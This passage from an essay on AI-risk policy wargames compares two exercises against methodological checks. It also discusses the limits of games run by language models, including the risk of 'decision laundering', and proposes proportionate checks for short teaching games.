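| Independent facilitators | No sign of outsiders; RAND's analysts interpreted the notes | No; designers ran the 43 games and wrote most of the study |
| Players who doubt the premise | Chosen for experience, with no stated effort to find doubters | Many already worked on AI or its risks |
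| Debrief that invites rejection | Players reassess their decisions; no question about the premise reported | Debrief held after play |
| Questionnaires | None reported | Charity planned to measure knowledge and attitudes |
| Changed premise | Altered versions planned, with the same attacker | Many runs, but no planned comparison |

Both exercises do fairly well on disclosure, the easiest check, and poorly on comparison. RAND's is closer to allowing a comparison because its script leaves little for a facilitator to decide. But Smith and colleagues made small changes to the scenario and the options between runs to sharpen the discussion. Such changes are sensible when exploring a problem, but in a comparison they would make it harder to tell what caused a difference.

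They also plan to look for trends over more runs to judge which policies are best. More runs would show more reliably what players prefer, but not that the preferred policy works.

### Games run by language models

Organisers who can't afford 20 groups of officials may be tempted to use AI instead. *Snow Globe* (2025) describes one such platform from IQT, a technology investor that serves American intelligence agencies. The platform's language models can play roles, invent plot developments, evaluate the outcome and run whole games without people. A thousand runs would almost eliminate the effect of chance, but any bias in the model would remain, and the result would look much more reliable than it was.

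AI players don't behave quite like people either. *Humans Are More Diverse* found that leading models chose extreme strategies in simplified AI races and varied less than human players. In a game about NATO's defence of the Arctic, NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) reports that models tended to make states act too rationally, which can leave out leaders' psychology and political instability. *GPS-Bench* (2026) cites a review of 35 studies that used language models as simulated people, 15 of which relied on plausibility alone.

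Glenn Matlin and Mark Riedl, who co-wrote *Shall We Play a Game?* (Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025), warned in 2026 of "decision laundering". The phrase suggests passing a preference through a model so that it looks like the result of an analysis. For example, an official could say that a thousand simulations favoured a pause, even though a sentence in the prompt had described unchecked AI as dangerous. Matlin and Riedl want anyone who lets language models run a game to provide an auditable case for relying on them.

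An outsider would need a lot of detail to audit an exercise. *Humans Are More Diverse* treats a result as confirmation only if the researchers have fixed and recorded the test plan, the exact model, the prompts and settings, the number of completed games and the rules for excluding any. If a model adjudicates the game, the record should also include its stated reasons for each ruling, although those may not be what produced the ruling.

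Wargame designers have argued in War on the Rocks that using a computer doesn't by itself make a game rigorous. A 2025 Defense One article accepts AI in games on familiar subjects, where people can cross-check the results, but considers it most dangerous to build a new system to study a poorly understood problem. A loss-of-control game run by language models would be such a system.

Models are more useful for making the other checks easier. Panda and Reddie suggest using them to look for inconsistencies in a scenario before anyone plays it, and to search hundreds of pages of notes for moments when players' stated reasons didn't match their decisions. A human analyst can then verify each one.

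### Checks for a two-hour game

A teacher with 15 students and a free afternoon could fairly object that independent facilitators, two questionnaires and 20 runs would ruin the game and make no sense for a single class. War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, also warns that heavy rules can overwhelm the learning in a teaching game. The college is borrowing from a nineteenth-century style of wargame in which an umpire's judgement replaced most of the rulebook.

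The checks on an exercise should match what its organiser claims afterwards. A class that plays a crisis to practise making decisions, and publishes nothing, needs very few. The teacher can say at the start who wrote the scenario and why, explain that it is not evidence of how likely the crisis is, and leave ten minutes at the end for objections. An organiser who publishes a list of missing plans should also include the written premises and the players' backgrounds. Repeated runs become necessary when somebody tells a government that the exercise supports a particular policy.

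A teaching game can also mislead its players. Rubel points out that players gain knowledge from any game, whatever its purpose, and that some of it may be false. A student who leaves convinced that treaties always fail may one day advise a minister. So if the session runs late, the teacher should shorten other parts before cutting the ten minutes for objections.

A large organisation could run the full comparison. Twenty two-hour runs with 12 players each would take 480 player-hours, about a third of what RAND's series had used by autumn 2025. RAND designed its sessions to be repeated with many different groups, and it would mainly have to rewrite the second briefing and its options to change the attacker.
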